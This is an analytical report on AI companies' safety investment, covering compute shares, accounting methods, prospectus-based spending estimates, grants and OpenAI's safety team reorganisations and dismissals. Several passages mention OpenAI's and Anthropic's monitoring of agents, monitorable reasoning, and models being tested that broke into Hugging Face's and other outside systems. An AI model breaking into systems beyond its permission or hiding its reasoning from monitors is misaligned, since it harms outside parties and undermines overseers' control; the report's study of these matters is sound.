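A single week's measurement can't show a trend, and the share could change a great deal from one week to the next. Suppose a company normally uses 100 units of research compute a week, of which 40 go to one large training run and 6 to safety. When the run ends and its chips move to serving customers, the safety share rises from 6% to 10%, though the safety researchers have done nothing differently. A pause in training, such as the one OpenAI announced in August 2026, would have the same effect if the company used the chips outside research or left them idle. Anthropic plans to publish its measurements regularly, and averaging them over several months would deal with this problem.

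Such a series would still not supply the missing figure for 2023, so it could not show whether safety's share of Anthropic's research compute has risen or fallen since then. The share has doubled if it was 3% that year and halved if it was 12%.

In absolute terms, Anthropic's safety researchers almost certainly use far more compute than they did when the pause letter came out. Suppose the company's research compute only doubled each year between July 2023 and July 2026, which is slower than the growth in the world's total chip capacity. It would have ended up eight times as large, and safety compute would have grown unless safety already took at least 48% of research compute in 2023. If research compute tripled each year, that share would have had to be at least 162%, which is impossible. As in Gan's scenario, this growth could have happened without any change in the company's priorities.

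### Whether safety research needs as much compute

The 6% share is far below the one-third of budgets that Bengio and colleagues proposed in October 2023, but budgets also pay for people. Anthropic argues that compute is an imperfect measure of investment in safety. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on computing power. According to Infobae, the company adds that such research usually needs less compute than training very large frontier models.

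Building a more capable model eventually requires training a large one, but a researcher studying why models deceive people can often work with a small model, as Claude did in Anthropic's August 2026 experiment on alignment research, or test a large model that another team has already trained. Ten good researchers could be fully occupied using a tiny part of a company's chips. A company might therefore put equal effort into safety and capability, measured in people or ideas, and still use much less compute for safety.

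But the argument that safety needs little compute also suits a company that would rather use its chips for other purposes, and Superalignment's experience is evidence against it. That team wanted more compute than it got and, according to one source, had ideas it could not test without more. The argument is also weaker now that agents do part of the research, because every extra agent uses chips. A company could help settle this by publishing how much compute its safety teams asked for and how much they received. If safety teams got 6% of the company's compute and had every request granted, that would suggest that people or ideas were the limit, whereas the same share with half the requests refused would mean that safety research was short of chips.

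### What the 12% measures

Anthropic published a second percentage, 12%, with the first, and news organizations have described it in two incompatible ways. Soni wrote that the safety share rose to 12% for research carried out by AI itself. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that AI-driven research made up 12% of Anthropic's R&D compute, which would measure automation, not safety work.

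Suppose Anthropic used 1,000 hours of chip time for R&D, and AI led the work in 300 of them. In Soni's version, 36 of those 300 hours went to safety. In the EconoTimes version, AI would have led the work in only 120 of the 1,000 hours, and it would be unknown how many of those went to safety.

Soni's version is almost certainly correct. Business Today and Infobae both give 12% as the share of AI-led research compute that went to safety, and Infobae specifies safety projects. The EconoTimes item is a short summary from late October, more than five weeks after the disclosure. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* says that 6% to 12% of Anthropic's computing resources went to "safety monitoring", depending on the type of research. This fits Soni's reading of the two numbers but is otherwise imprecise, since the total was research compute rather than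 all computing resources, and the work included alignment and interpretability as well as tests.

If safety accounted for 12% of AI-led compute but 6% of all research compute, then safety work at Anthropic relies on agents more than capability work does. Anthropic said that Claude led 26% of its AI R&D work in August. That figure measures work rather than compute, but if AI-led projects also used 26% of research compute in the July week, about half of safety compute would have gone to AI-led projects, compared with about a quarter of capability compute.

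So far, there is no sign that Anthropic's safety researchers are falling behind their colleagues in using agents, which would have reduced safety's share of the research being done. However, the gap may come from large training runs, which use an enormous number of chips. If people still direct these runs, the runs increase the human-led total and make safety's share of it look small. Safety and capability researchers might use agents to the same extent in ordinary experiments.

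### OpenAI's 20% monitoring overhead

A second, unrelated 20% figure appeared in August 2026. OpenAI had begun using a new system to monitor its riskiest work after models it was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The system adds about 20% to the compute cost of the work it covers, according to *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI said it would not bill customers for this.

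With a 20% overhead, a training job that needs 100 hours of chip time uses 120 hours when monitored, so monitoring accounts for a sixth of the total, or 17%. The company-wide share depends on how much of the work the system covers. Monitoring a tenth of OpenAI's computing would add 2% to the company's total, and monitoring half would add 10%. OpenAI described the covered work as its riskiest, which suggests that monitoring uses well below 20% of all compute, though how far below is unclear.

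The monitoring overhead cannot be compared directly with Anthropic's 6%, because monitoring is a safeguard on work already under way, while the 6% covers research and testing. Anthropic also monitors its agents, but its August figures give the share of agent decisions that monitors blocked, about one in 47,000, rather than the compute used for monitoring. Either company could be devoting a larger share of its compute to both kinds of work.

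If OpenAI doubled its risky training, its monitoring compute would also double and the overhead would stay at 20%, but if Anthropic doubled its capability research and left safety research alone, its 6% figure would fall to about 3%. An overhead shows how much extra compute a company is willing to use to make a given piece of work safer, but it shows little about how the company divides its resources between safety and capability.

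The new monitoring could plausibly count toward the old pledge, which OpenAI told the senators covered safety efforts across the company. With a fleet that triples every year, OpenAI's chips produce 2,700 units of computing in the pledge's fourth year, which began in July 2026. If the system covered 5% of that, or 135 units, monitoring would use 27 units in a year. A fifth of the 2023 stock comes to less than that, 20 units, over all four years. On the broadest reading, OpenAI could therefore keep its promise with this one safeguard, without doing any research on aligning superintelligence.

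### A common method of accounting

Nobody can compare companies' figures for safety compute until the companies agree on what to count. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, November 2026) proposed a way to count it. Dean and Larsen want companies to slow AI development by moving chips away from capability research. Outsiders would need reliable accounts of compute use to confirm that a company had done so, and the same accounts would show how much compute goes to safety.

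First, a company would log every job that runs on its chips, including who started it, the type of chip, the time and how many hours it took. For R&D jobs, the log would also include the code and data, which agent, if any, launched the job, and any further jobs it launched. For monitoring jobs, it would identify the work being monitored. With this log, OpenAI could report the compute it uses for monitoring both as a share of all its compute and as an overhead on the work being monitored.

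Next, the company would convert the hours to a common unit, such as the hours an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, would need for the same work. Otherwise, it could give a safety team its oldest machines and report their hours as though the machines were new. The company would then sort the jobs into capability work and everything else, partly with AI and partly by hand. It would also estimate how much of its compute was idle because chips were broken, held in reserve or not yet in use.

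The result would be a short table. Dean and Larsen illustrate it with invented numbers.

| Use of compute | What it includes | Share in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | Any research that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer | 64% |
| Serving customers | Answering requests through apps and other products | 19% |
| Customer traffic reused in training | Requests and answers that feed into more capable models | 2% |
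| Safeguard classifiers | Programs that check for misuse | 4% |
| Non-capabilities R&D | Research with minimal effect on capabilities | 4% |
| Idle | Spare, broken or newly installed chips | 7% |

A company could use this table to claim three different safety shares, all of them accurate. Non-capabilities R&D is 4% of all compute and 5.9% of R&D compute, the latter very close to Anthropic's 6%. If the company adds the classifiers, it can report 8% of all compute. A reader who has the whole table can calculate the company's share the same way a rival calculated its own.

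The company would publish the table regularly, perhaps every two weeks, with its conversion rates for chips, an explanation of its method and an estimate of the error. It would also describe about 30 non-capabilities projects, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they use. If the draws are independent, a project that uses a tenth of that compute has a 96% chance of being listed, and one that uses a hundredth has a 26% chance. Outsiders would therefore probably see the biggest projects included in the safety figure and could judge whether they are safety work.

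Dean and Larsen recommend that companies publish the accounts in documents where false statements carry a penalty. They would start with the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires of frontier developers and later move to financial disclosures.

Finally, an independent auditor would check the accounts. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, divides this task in two. Auditors must confirm that the chips they can see are doing what the company says, and that the company is using no others. Anthropic has already said it will embed evaluators from several outside organizations to monitor measures such as its compute figures. Dean and Larsen accept that a company determined to cheat could defeat the basic version of their method, but think stricter auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If they mean 6% of all compute, auditors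 could catch a company that secretly kept most of its chips on capability research, but the error would still be larger than the 4% that safety research might account for.

The rule for sorting computing jobs into safety and capability work is the hardest part to get right. Dean and Larsen would count any job that improves capabilities even slightly as capability work, which is stricter than the rule Anthropic used for its 6% figure. Under Dean and Larsen's rule, most of the work on human feedback that Delaney and colleagues counted as safety research would be capability work.

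*How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) defends a bias toward classifying projects as capability work. If the purpose is to slow AI development, wrongly including a harmless project does much less harm than overlooking one that speeds up development. The paper also proposes treating work that needs little computing as negligible, whatever its subject. That makes sense for a limit on capability research, but the accounts would then barely count important safety research done with few chips.

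The remaining category, non-capabilities R&D, also covers more than safety. Westover and Sheffield would let companies include narrow product development in it, so a company could report growth there by spending more on polishing its app. To measure safety work, the accounts would need a separate line for it, and preferably another for research that serves both safety and capability. Companies could then report that shared research openly instead of having to classify it as one or the other.

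Dean and Larsen say they published quickly and are not very confident in any given detail. The details matter less for tracking change than for limiting capability research, provided that a company uses the same rules in every report. A company that still has records of which jobs it ran in 2023 could also apply the rules to a few months from before and after the pause letter. This would provide an earlier figure for comparison, which Anthropic's 6% lacks.

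## How much money goes to safety

Frontier AI companies do not report safety as a separate cost. Spending would otherwise be the most convenient measure of safety work, because salaries, chips and outside contracts can all be counted in dollars. The best estimate comes from Anthropic's 2026 share prospectus, which implies that the company spent roughly $360 million on compute for safety research in the first half of the year. Pay for safety staff probably adds at least $100 million. Companies' pledges to outside researchers are easier to find but are much weaker evidence of their priorities.

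### Why company accounts do not answer the question

Accounts sort costs by the part of the business they support. Anthropic has three main categories, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026): running Claude for paying customers, research and development, and sales and marketing. Safety work falls into more than one of these categories. Paying a researcher to study deception in models is a research cost, as is paying a colleague to make the same models better at coding. A filter that checks customers' requests for signs of misuse is more naturally a cost of serving those customers.

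Chips are even harder to attribute to safety work than staff are, because the same chip could run a safety experiment in the morning and process customer requests in the afternoon. Anthropic treats its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it divides it between training, research and customers.

The other companies' financial accounts contain even less information about safety spending. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI researchers belong to businesses that also sell advertising. OpenAI has filed for a share offering, but the filing is confidential. xAI is part of the rocket company SpaceX, which sold shares to the public in June 2026.

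### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic filed a confidential draft of its prospectus in June 2026 and published a later version on October 26. Companies are legally liable for false statements in a prospectus, so its figures deserve more trust than those in a blog post. Wang and Soni (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, that the draft did not disclose how much Anthropic spent on safety research. The detailed accounts of the public version in Tom's Hardware and other news outlets do not mention such a figure either.

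In the draft, Anthropic called its safety efforts "resource-intensive", said their returns were unclear, and said it had to divide limited funds between compute, expensive AI talent and safety. The draft also said safety research competes with model development for skilled researchers, according to a September summary in The Indian Express (2026). The public version warns that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", as quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026). Slower gains matter commercially because, as Wang and Soni report, new models drive Anthropic's revenue.

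These passages show that the company sees a trade-off, but not how it resolves it. Companies write such warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the passages cover what might happen as well as what has happened. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, thinks Anthropic is playing down its willingness to bear real costs for safety because it wants to sound like a normal company. If so, the prospectus is biased in the opposite direction from the company's public statements, where it has reason to advertise a large safety effort.

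Anthropic could easily have paid for another hundred safety researchers. It had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, up from $20.3 billion six months earlier, although it has promised far more than that to its chip and cloud suppliers over the next decade. Chips were scarcer than money. Anthropic told investors that it had consistently had more customer demand than compute, so it could have used its safety research chips to serve paying customers instead.

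### An estimate of what safety compute costs

Anthropic reported $8.95 billion in compute and infrastructure costs for the first half of 2026. In one week of July, about 6% of its research compute went to safety. Research's share of the total is unknown. If it was between 30% and 70%, and the 6% figure also held for the first half of the year, safety compute cost between about $160 million and $380 million in those six months.

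The cost categories in the prospectus narrow this range. Anthropic spent $2.38 billion of its compute bill on serving paying customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access to Claude took at most another $640 million, which leaves at least $5.93 billion, or 66%, for training, research and Anthropic's internal use of Claude. Epoch AI had earlier estimated from leaked 2025 figures that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on serving customers, a research share of 60%.

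| Assumption about research compute | Research compute | Safety compute at 6% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of the total | $2.7 billion | $161 million |
| Two-thirds of the Tom's Hardware minimum | $4.0 billion | $237 million |
| 60%, as in Epoch AI's figures for 2025 | $5.4 billion | $322 million |
| All of the Tom's Hardware minimum | $5.9 billion | $356 million |
| 70% of the total | $6.3 billion | $376 million |

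The second row subtracts one-third for internal use unrelated to research, such as a salesperson asking Claude to draft an email. That share is probably too high, so the true figure is more likely to be above $300 million than below it.

The 6% is less reliable than the research share. It comes from a single week, two weeks after the half-year ended. If the half-year average was 3% or 12%, every figure in the last column would halve or double. The 6% is also a share of computing rather than cost, so a safety team that used older, cheaper chips would cost less than its share suggests.

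The estimate is still good enough to show that safety spending rose over the year, but not that safety's share of spending did. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic spent $1.2 billion to $1.3 billion on compute for training, research and internal use combined, about a fifth of the 2026 figure. Safety spending could have reached $356 million in that period only if it made up more than a quarter of the total.

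Because Anthropic was short of chips, safety research may have cost it more in lost sales than in chip bills. The company took in $16.3 billion in the half-year, or almost $7 for each dollar of compute it used to serve paying customers. At that rate, the $356 million of compute used for safety research would have brought in about $2.4 billion. This is an upper estimate, since extra customers would probably have been less profitable than the average one. The same argument applies to all of Anthropic's research, most of which is meant to pay for itself through better models.

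### Pay, safeguards and delay

The largest omission is staff pay. Anthropic's revenue and its $693 million operating loss imply operating costs of about $17 billion, of which about $8 billion was not compute. That $8 billion covers salaries and shares for a workforce that had reached about 5,300 by the end of September, along with marketing, fees to the cloud companies that resell Claude, and every other non-compute cost. Nobody outside the company can tell how much went to safety staff.

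Anthropic has said that hundreds of its employees are dedicated to safety. If that means 200 to 500 people, and each costs $1 million a year in salary and shares (a guess, but a reasonable one for AI researchers), their pay comes to between $100 million and $250 million over six months. Adding a compute cost of $240 million to $390 million gives a total of roughly $340 million to $640 million, or 2% to 4% of Anthropic's operating costs.

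Bengio and colleagues proposed that companies spend a third of their AI research budget on safety. For Anthropic, that would have been far more, nearly $2 billion for the half-year, counting only research compute.

The total also omits the cost of safeguards that run while customers use Claude, security against model theft, and payments to outside testers. Each 1% of customer-serving compute that goes to misuse filters would add $24 million.

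Some safety costs, such as revenue lost to delays, don't appear as spending. According to an October article in The Indian Express (2026), Anthropic delayed the initial training of an advanced model by more than a month to improve its protection against theft, and suspended some cybersecurity tests and higher-risk training after its models broke into outside systems. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, or $5.6 billion a month. If a new model would have raised monthly revenue by 10%, releasing it a month late would cost $560 million, more than the estimated spending on safety compute over half a year.

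Enforcing its rules also costs Anthropic revenue. The company estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking those rules. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) reports revenue of $33 billion for that period, so those customers paid between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion. Stricter enforcement would give up some of that money, but not all of the loss would be a cost of safety. The rule-breakers probably included rival AI companies that were training their own models on Claude's answers, and Anthropic has commercial reasons to stop them.

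### Grants to outside researchers

Companies also pledge money to outside researchers, usually in public announcements of round sums. In October 2023 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million for independent research. Philanthropists supplied part of the money. That December OpenAI, with help from former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, announced $10 million in grants for research on the problem its Superalignment team was studying.

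The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, gave away a total of $7.6 million in 2024. In March 2026 it promised at least $1 billion within a year for several causes, including medical research.

Anthropic made an even larger promise in October 2026, to commit 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund. Mint cites a listing price of $74 a share from the prospectus, which would make the fund's 847 million shares worth about $63 billion. But Anthropic owns the fund outright, so assigning shares to it does not transfer money to anyone else. The fund's possible uses include donations to nonprofits, direct payments to groups of people and help with AI's effects on the labor market, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. The examples do not include safety research, though donations to nonprofits could fund it.

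| Source of the money | Date | Promised or paid | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund | October 2023 | More than $10 million promised | AI safety |
| OpenAI's Superalignment grants | December 2023 | $10 million promised | AI safety |
| OpenAI's nonprofit | 2024 | $7.6 million paid | All causes |
| OpenAI Foundation | March 2026 | At least $1 billion promised within a year | Several causes |
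| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | October 2026 | 5% of the company's shares promised | Public benefit in general |

Only the two smallest promises in the table are specifically for AI safety, and the one payment covers every cause the nonprofit supported. If a tenth of the OpenAI Foundation's $1 billion went to AI safety, that would be $100 million, five times the two 2023 programs combined, while a hundredth would be $10 million. The foundation has until March 2027 to keep its promise. Only a list of payments by cause could show which amount is closer, and it may take a while to appear because American nonprofits can file their tax return for one year as late as November of the next.

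Grants would be poor evidence of a company's priorities even if the company paid them in full and on time, because they are small compared with its internal spending. Anthropic's estimated safety compute cost about $2 million a day in early 2026, so a $10 million program would cover about five days. This comparison is a little unfair to programs announced in 2023, when Anthropic's revenue for the year was only $41 million, but the companies have since grown much faster than the grants that are clearly for safety.

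The people who decide on grants may also have little say over a company's chips and staff. A foundation's board can give generously while the company's executives turn down their own safety team's requests for compute. According to Kahn's sources, OpenAI was refusing the Superalignment team's requests for compute in the same period that it announced its $10 million for outside researchers. Its grants were a very misleading guide to its priorities that winter.

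The case for grants as safety work in their own right is stronger. A small sum can fund many researchers outside the companies, relative to the size of the field. At $200,000 a year for each researcher, $10 million pays for 50 researchers for a year, and McAleese first estimated that the whole field of technical AI safety had only about 300 people in 2022. Researchers at universities and nonprofits can also publish results that embarrass a company, which may be harder for its own employees.

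Grants are easier to verify than internal budgets because the recipients can confirm how much they received. Once a university has the money, the company also cannot take it back to give to a product team that needs more chips.

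## How OpenAI's safety teams changed

Since 2023 OpenAI has closed three teams that dealt with the dangers of advanced AI, and it may have closed a fourth. In July 2026 it put its safety teams under a vice president who also oversees research. Critics see these changes as a sign that safety matters less and less to the company. OpenAI says its safety staff is growing and working more closely with the people who build its models. Closures and resignations are easier to observe than budgets, but most of them fit both accounts.

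| Team | Dates | Heads | Main task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | July 2023 to May 2024 | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike | Finding ways to control AI smarter than people |
| Preparedness | October 2023 to July 2026, though OpenAI denies that it closed | Aleksander Mądry, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, Dylan Scandinaro | Assessing models for catastrophic risks |
| AGI Readiness | Until October 2024 | Miles Brundage | Advising on how ready OpenAI and the world were for AGI |
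| Mission Alignment | September 2024 to February 2026 | Joshua Achiam | Explaining OpenAI's mission to staff and the public |

### Superalignment

Superalignment had unusually direct access to OpenAI's leadership because one of its two heads, Sutskever, was the company's chief scientist. That access weakened after the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023. Sutskever then seemed to disappear from view, according to Goldman and Kahn (2024) in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*.

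The team was losing people before it closed. In April 2024 OpenAI fired one of its members, Leopold Aschenbrenner, and a former member, Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

Both heads resigned in mid-May. Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was safe and beneficial, but Leike said he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities, until they "reached a breaking point", and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman agreed with Leike on X that OpenAI had a lot more to do. On May 17 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had dissolved the team and would fold its work into other research.

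John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder, took over responsibility for alignment. He left for Anthropic in August, as Leike had done in May, but described OpenAI very differently. Schulman said he was leaving to focus on alignment and return to technical work, not because he lacked support. He said OpenAI's leaders had been keen to invest in the field, according to *OpenAI продовжує трясти*, an article on the Ukrainian news site 24tv.ua.

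Leike and Schulman ran alignment one after the other, so their accounts could both be accurate. OpenAI may have supported the work better after the embarrassment in May, or given Schulman more of what he asked for because he was a cofounder. Schulman may also have been polite about colleagues of nearly nine years. Leike's account has more support, because several people who knew the team's work told Kahn that OpenAI had refused the team's requests for compute.

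### Preparedness

The Preparedness team dealt with nearer-term dangers. It assessed whether OpenAI's models could cause a catastrophe, for example by helping someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon, and designed ways to prevent that. OpenAI announced the team in October 2023 and published the team's rules, the Preparedness Framework, that December. The newsletter Obsolete incorrectly dates the team to December.

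The first two heads of OpenAI's Preparedness team did not stay long. In July 2024 OpenAI moved the first, Mądry, to research on AI reasoning without announcing the change. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry was at one point the only person in a safety role who "was empowered at all". His successor, Candela, stepped down around March 2025 and became, in his words, an intern on a health care team.

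An OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that Candela had been closely involved in writing the framework's second version. The company had also reorganized its safety work so that several teams now shared the work of Preparedness. A staff committee called the Safety Advisory Group decided which safeguards a model needed. Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at OpenAI for five years, chaired the group.

The post of head of Preparedness seems to have stayed empty until February 2026, when OpenAI hired Scandinaro from Anthropic. He held it for about five months. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and given its work to senior staff in other teams. An OpenAI spokesperson told ETV Bharat, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team" (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026). The spokesperson said OpenAI had research leaders for cybersecurity,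 for biological and chemical risks, and for AI that improves itself, all reporting to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

The dispute is largely about what to call the change. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) points out that both sides describe an arrangement in which different senior people are responsible for different risks. OpenAI had described a similar arrangement in April 2025. The more important question is whether anyone is still responsible for judging a model's risks as a whole. On OpenAI's account, that would be Jain, who has many other duties. Scandinaro stayed at the company to work on self-improving AI, and nobody appears to have lost their job.

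### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

The other two teams were further from technical research. Brundage, who led AGI Readiness, resigned in October 2024 after more than six years at OpenAI, and the company divided his staff among other teams. According to Obsolete, he cited limits on what he could publish. He also wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading AI company was ready for AGI, and that he did not think OpenAI's leaders would dispute this. He treated whether the companies would be ready in time as a separate question.

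TweakTown's *OpenAI safety researcher quits amid safety concerns about a human-level AI* reports that another safety researcher, Rosie Campbell, later resigned because she was troubled by how the culture had changed since so many important colleagues left. She also thought she could do more from outside. Departures can therefore cause further departures, even if the company's policy stays the same.

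OpenAI closed Mission Alignment in February 2026. The team's head, Achiam, became chief futurist and resigned that July. Mission Alignment mostly explained OpenAI's goals to employees and the public. Gizmodo describes it as the apparent successor to Superalignment, which misleadingly suggests that OpenAI had closed its main alignment team for a second time. Alignment research continued elsewhere in the company, and OpenAI still had a head of alignment, Mia Glaese, in July 2026. Counting all four teams equally therefore exaggerates how much research the closures ended.

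### The merger of safety and research

In July 2026 Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told staff he was leaving. He had joined in 2021 as a safety analyst and took over safety systems in 2024 from Lilian Weng, who left to help found another AI company. Zeff, who broke the story in Wired on July 10, reported that Heidecke's departure followed a reorganization that combined safety and research. Glaese became vice president of research and safety, overseeing all the safety teams. Jain became interim head of safety systems, reporting to Glaese. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*, a newsletter essay, points out that Glaese reports to the chief research officer, Mark Chen.

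Zeff's story includes no explanation from Heidecke, so Heidecke's exit is poor evidence for either reading. Chen explained the reorganization in a memo to staff, writing that OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them at shorter intervals, which made safety work harder to coordinate than ever. He told Wired that safety staff needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

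Chen's argument is reasonable. A safety team that first sees a model two weeks before launch can do little except object, but it can change the model if it helps plan the training. In his memo, though, Chen takes the faster pace as given and expects safety work to adapt to it. The people who asked for a pause wanted development to wait until safety work was ready.

Other senior people left at about the same time. Agarwal left in July, and the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, had left by mid-August after less than a year, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). Their reasons are not public. In February, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired a senior safety executive who opposed its plan to allow erotica on ChatGPT. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* reports that OpenAI said she had discriminated against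 a male colleague, an accusation she called "absolutely false".

### Robinson's criticism

In early October 2026, David Robinson published an essay in The Atlantic titled "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He had spent three and a half years at the company, so he joined around the time of the pause letter. He had helped write the Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. This work gave him a good view of how OpenAI treated safety under deadline pressure.

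Robinson objected above all to OpenAI's "iterative deployment," the practice of releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards as problems appear. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning, so that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, he thought he should have stayed to fight for this, but the pace of work made it nearly impossible.

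An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company kept its models from becoming more capable than it could safely manage, and that it paused training or held models back when necessary. This answers the charge of recklessness but not Robinson's main point, because a company that stops once it finds a danger is still finding dangers by trial and error.

His criticism also suggests that team structure alone does not determine how much safety work gets done. If a company is always rushing to launch its next product, a separate safety team will have too little time to test models, and safety staff inside the product teams will face the same deadlines as everyone else.

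### Three dismissals

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. All three had argued for keeping AI models monitorable, so that people can catch misbehavior by reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Wang had also signed a letter that summer from employees of several AI companies calling for an international effort to slow AI development.

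The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal article, republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Over the summer, Balesni proposed that AI companies agree not to build models whose reasoning people cannot read. He said OpenAI had allowed him to discuss this with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the nonprofit Redwood Research, and that he had removed company secrets first. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that was investigating how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He had argued inside OpenAI that METR needed more access. Greenblatt was also working on that investigation, under a contract with METR.

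On September 1 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing Signal messages with Greenblatt. About a week later OpenAI fired all three.

OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It described "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the researchers had disclosed, and said it had never fired anyone for raising concerns. The full statement is in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). OpenAI also told the Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal, though this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

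The researchers deny leaking anything and say they never received a written explanation. Greenblatt also denies being The Information's source. Korbak said OpenAI told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Wang said OpenAI told her she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She says she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access to it, and that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI's spokeswoman then told the Journal that the access itself was not a problem, which makes Wang's dismissal hard to understand.

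Outsiders cannot decide between these accounts while OpenAI keeps its evidence private. The company may have found serious violations that it cannot describe without revealing more secrets. Balesni is not certain of the motive. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes him saying part of him would prefer to blame a badly run investigation, paranoia and lack of sleep.

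Losing three people barely changes the size of a safety staff of about 200, but it could have a larger effect on those who remain. The three wrote to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). They also feared that OpenAI would use the episode to keep outside investigators away. OpenAI has not kept them out entirely. Later in October, it said it had run a trial in which METR and Redwood researchers worked inside the company to assess its safety systems, though METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share.

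### Falling priority or closer integration

Soon after Superalignment closed, the legal scholar Peter Salib argued in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* (2024) that safety had become a lower priority at the company. He wrote that OpenAI was arguably the best place in the world to work on AI risk, since it had the best models, plenty of money and many talented staff. In his view, people who believed the danger was deadly serious would leave only if the company had clearly abandoned safety work. He rejected the possibility that OpenAI had simply outgrown the team, arguing that Sutskever and Leike could easily have moved to well-paid work on making models more capable.

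The weak point in Salib's argument is its premise. Leike could continue the same research at Anthropic, so leaving OpenAI did not mean giving up on the problem. Sutskever had tried and failed to remove his chief executive, which would be reason enough for most people to leave. Salib's argument shows that the people who left probably weren't defending an obsolete department, but it doesn't show that OpenAI had abandoned safety altogether. Leike's own testimony and the reports about compute are better evidence for Salib's conclusion.

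The case for integration is based on a known weakness of separate safety teams, whose warnings can go unread because, The Next Web argues, the people who assess the risks are not the people who build the systems. Moving experts on biological weapons or hacking into the teams that build models lets them do their analysis alongside the engineers, and many organizations have done the same with their security staff. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* quotes Anthropic describing its own safety work in similar terms, as "not siloed into one function".

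But integration can keep disagreements about safety from reaching the chief executive. A separate safety team can object openly to a launch, and the chief executive then has to decide between its head and the head of research. A vice president responsible for both safety and research may settle the disagreement herself. This could work well under Glaese, who had been head of alignment. But her successor might have spent a career building products, and safety staff could bypass that person only through the company's safety committees.

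Three kinds of evidence would help to separate the two readings.

| Evidence | If priority fell | If safety staff moved closer to development | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff retained | Most members of a closed team leave or change subject | Most continue the same work in their new teams | The exits of leaders, and a few rough counts |
| Authority to delay a release | Launches usually go ahead despite objections | Objections change or delay launches at least as often as before | Some pauses, but no record of objections |
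| Compute granted | Safety researchers get less, or wait longer for it | They get as much as before, or more | Reports about Superalignment, but no later figures by team |

The evidence on staffing is mixed. Kokotajlo's count suggests that OpenAI lost about half its specialists in the long-term risks of AGI in 2024. Turnover among senior people was also high. Of the five technical leaders OpenAI named to a new Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, only two still had the same or similar jobs by April 2025, according to Obsolete. OpenAI says its safety teams are growing, but it has given no earlier figure to compare with Kolter's count of about 200. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing how many members of each closed team were still doing similar work a year later.

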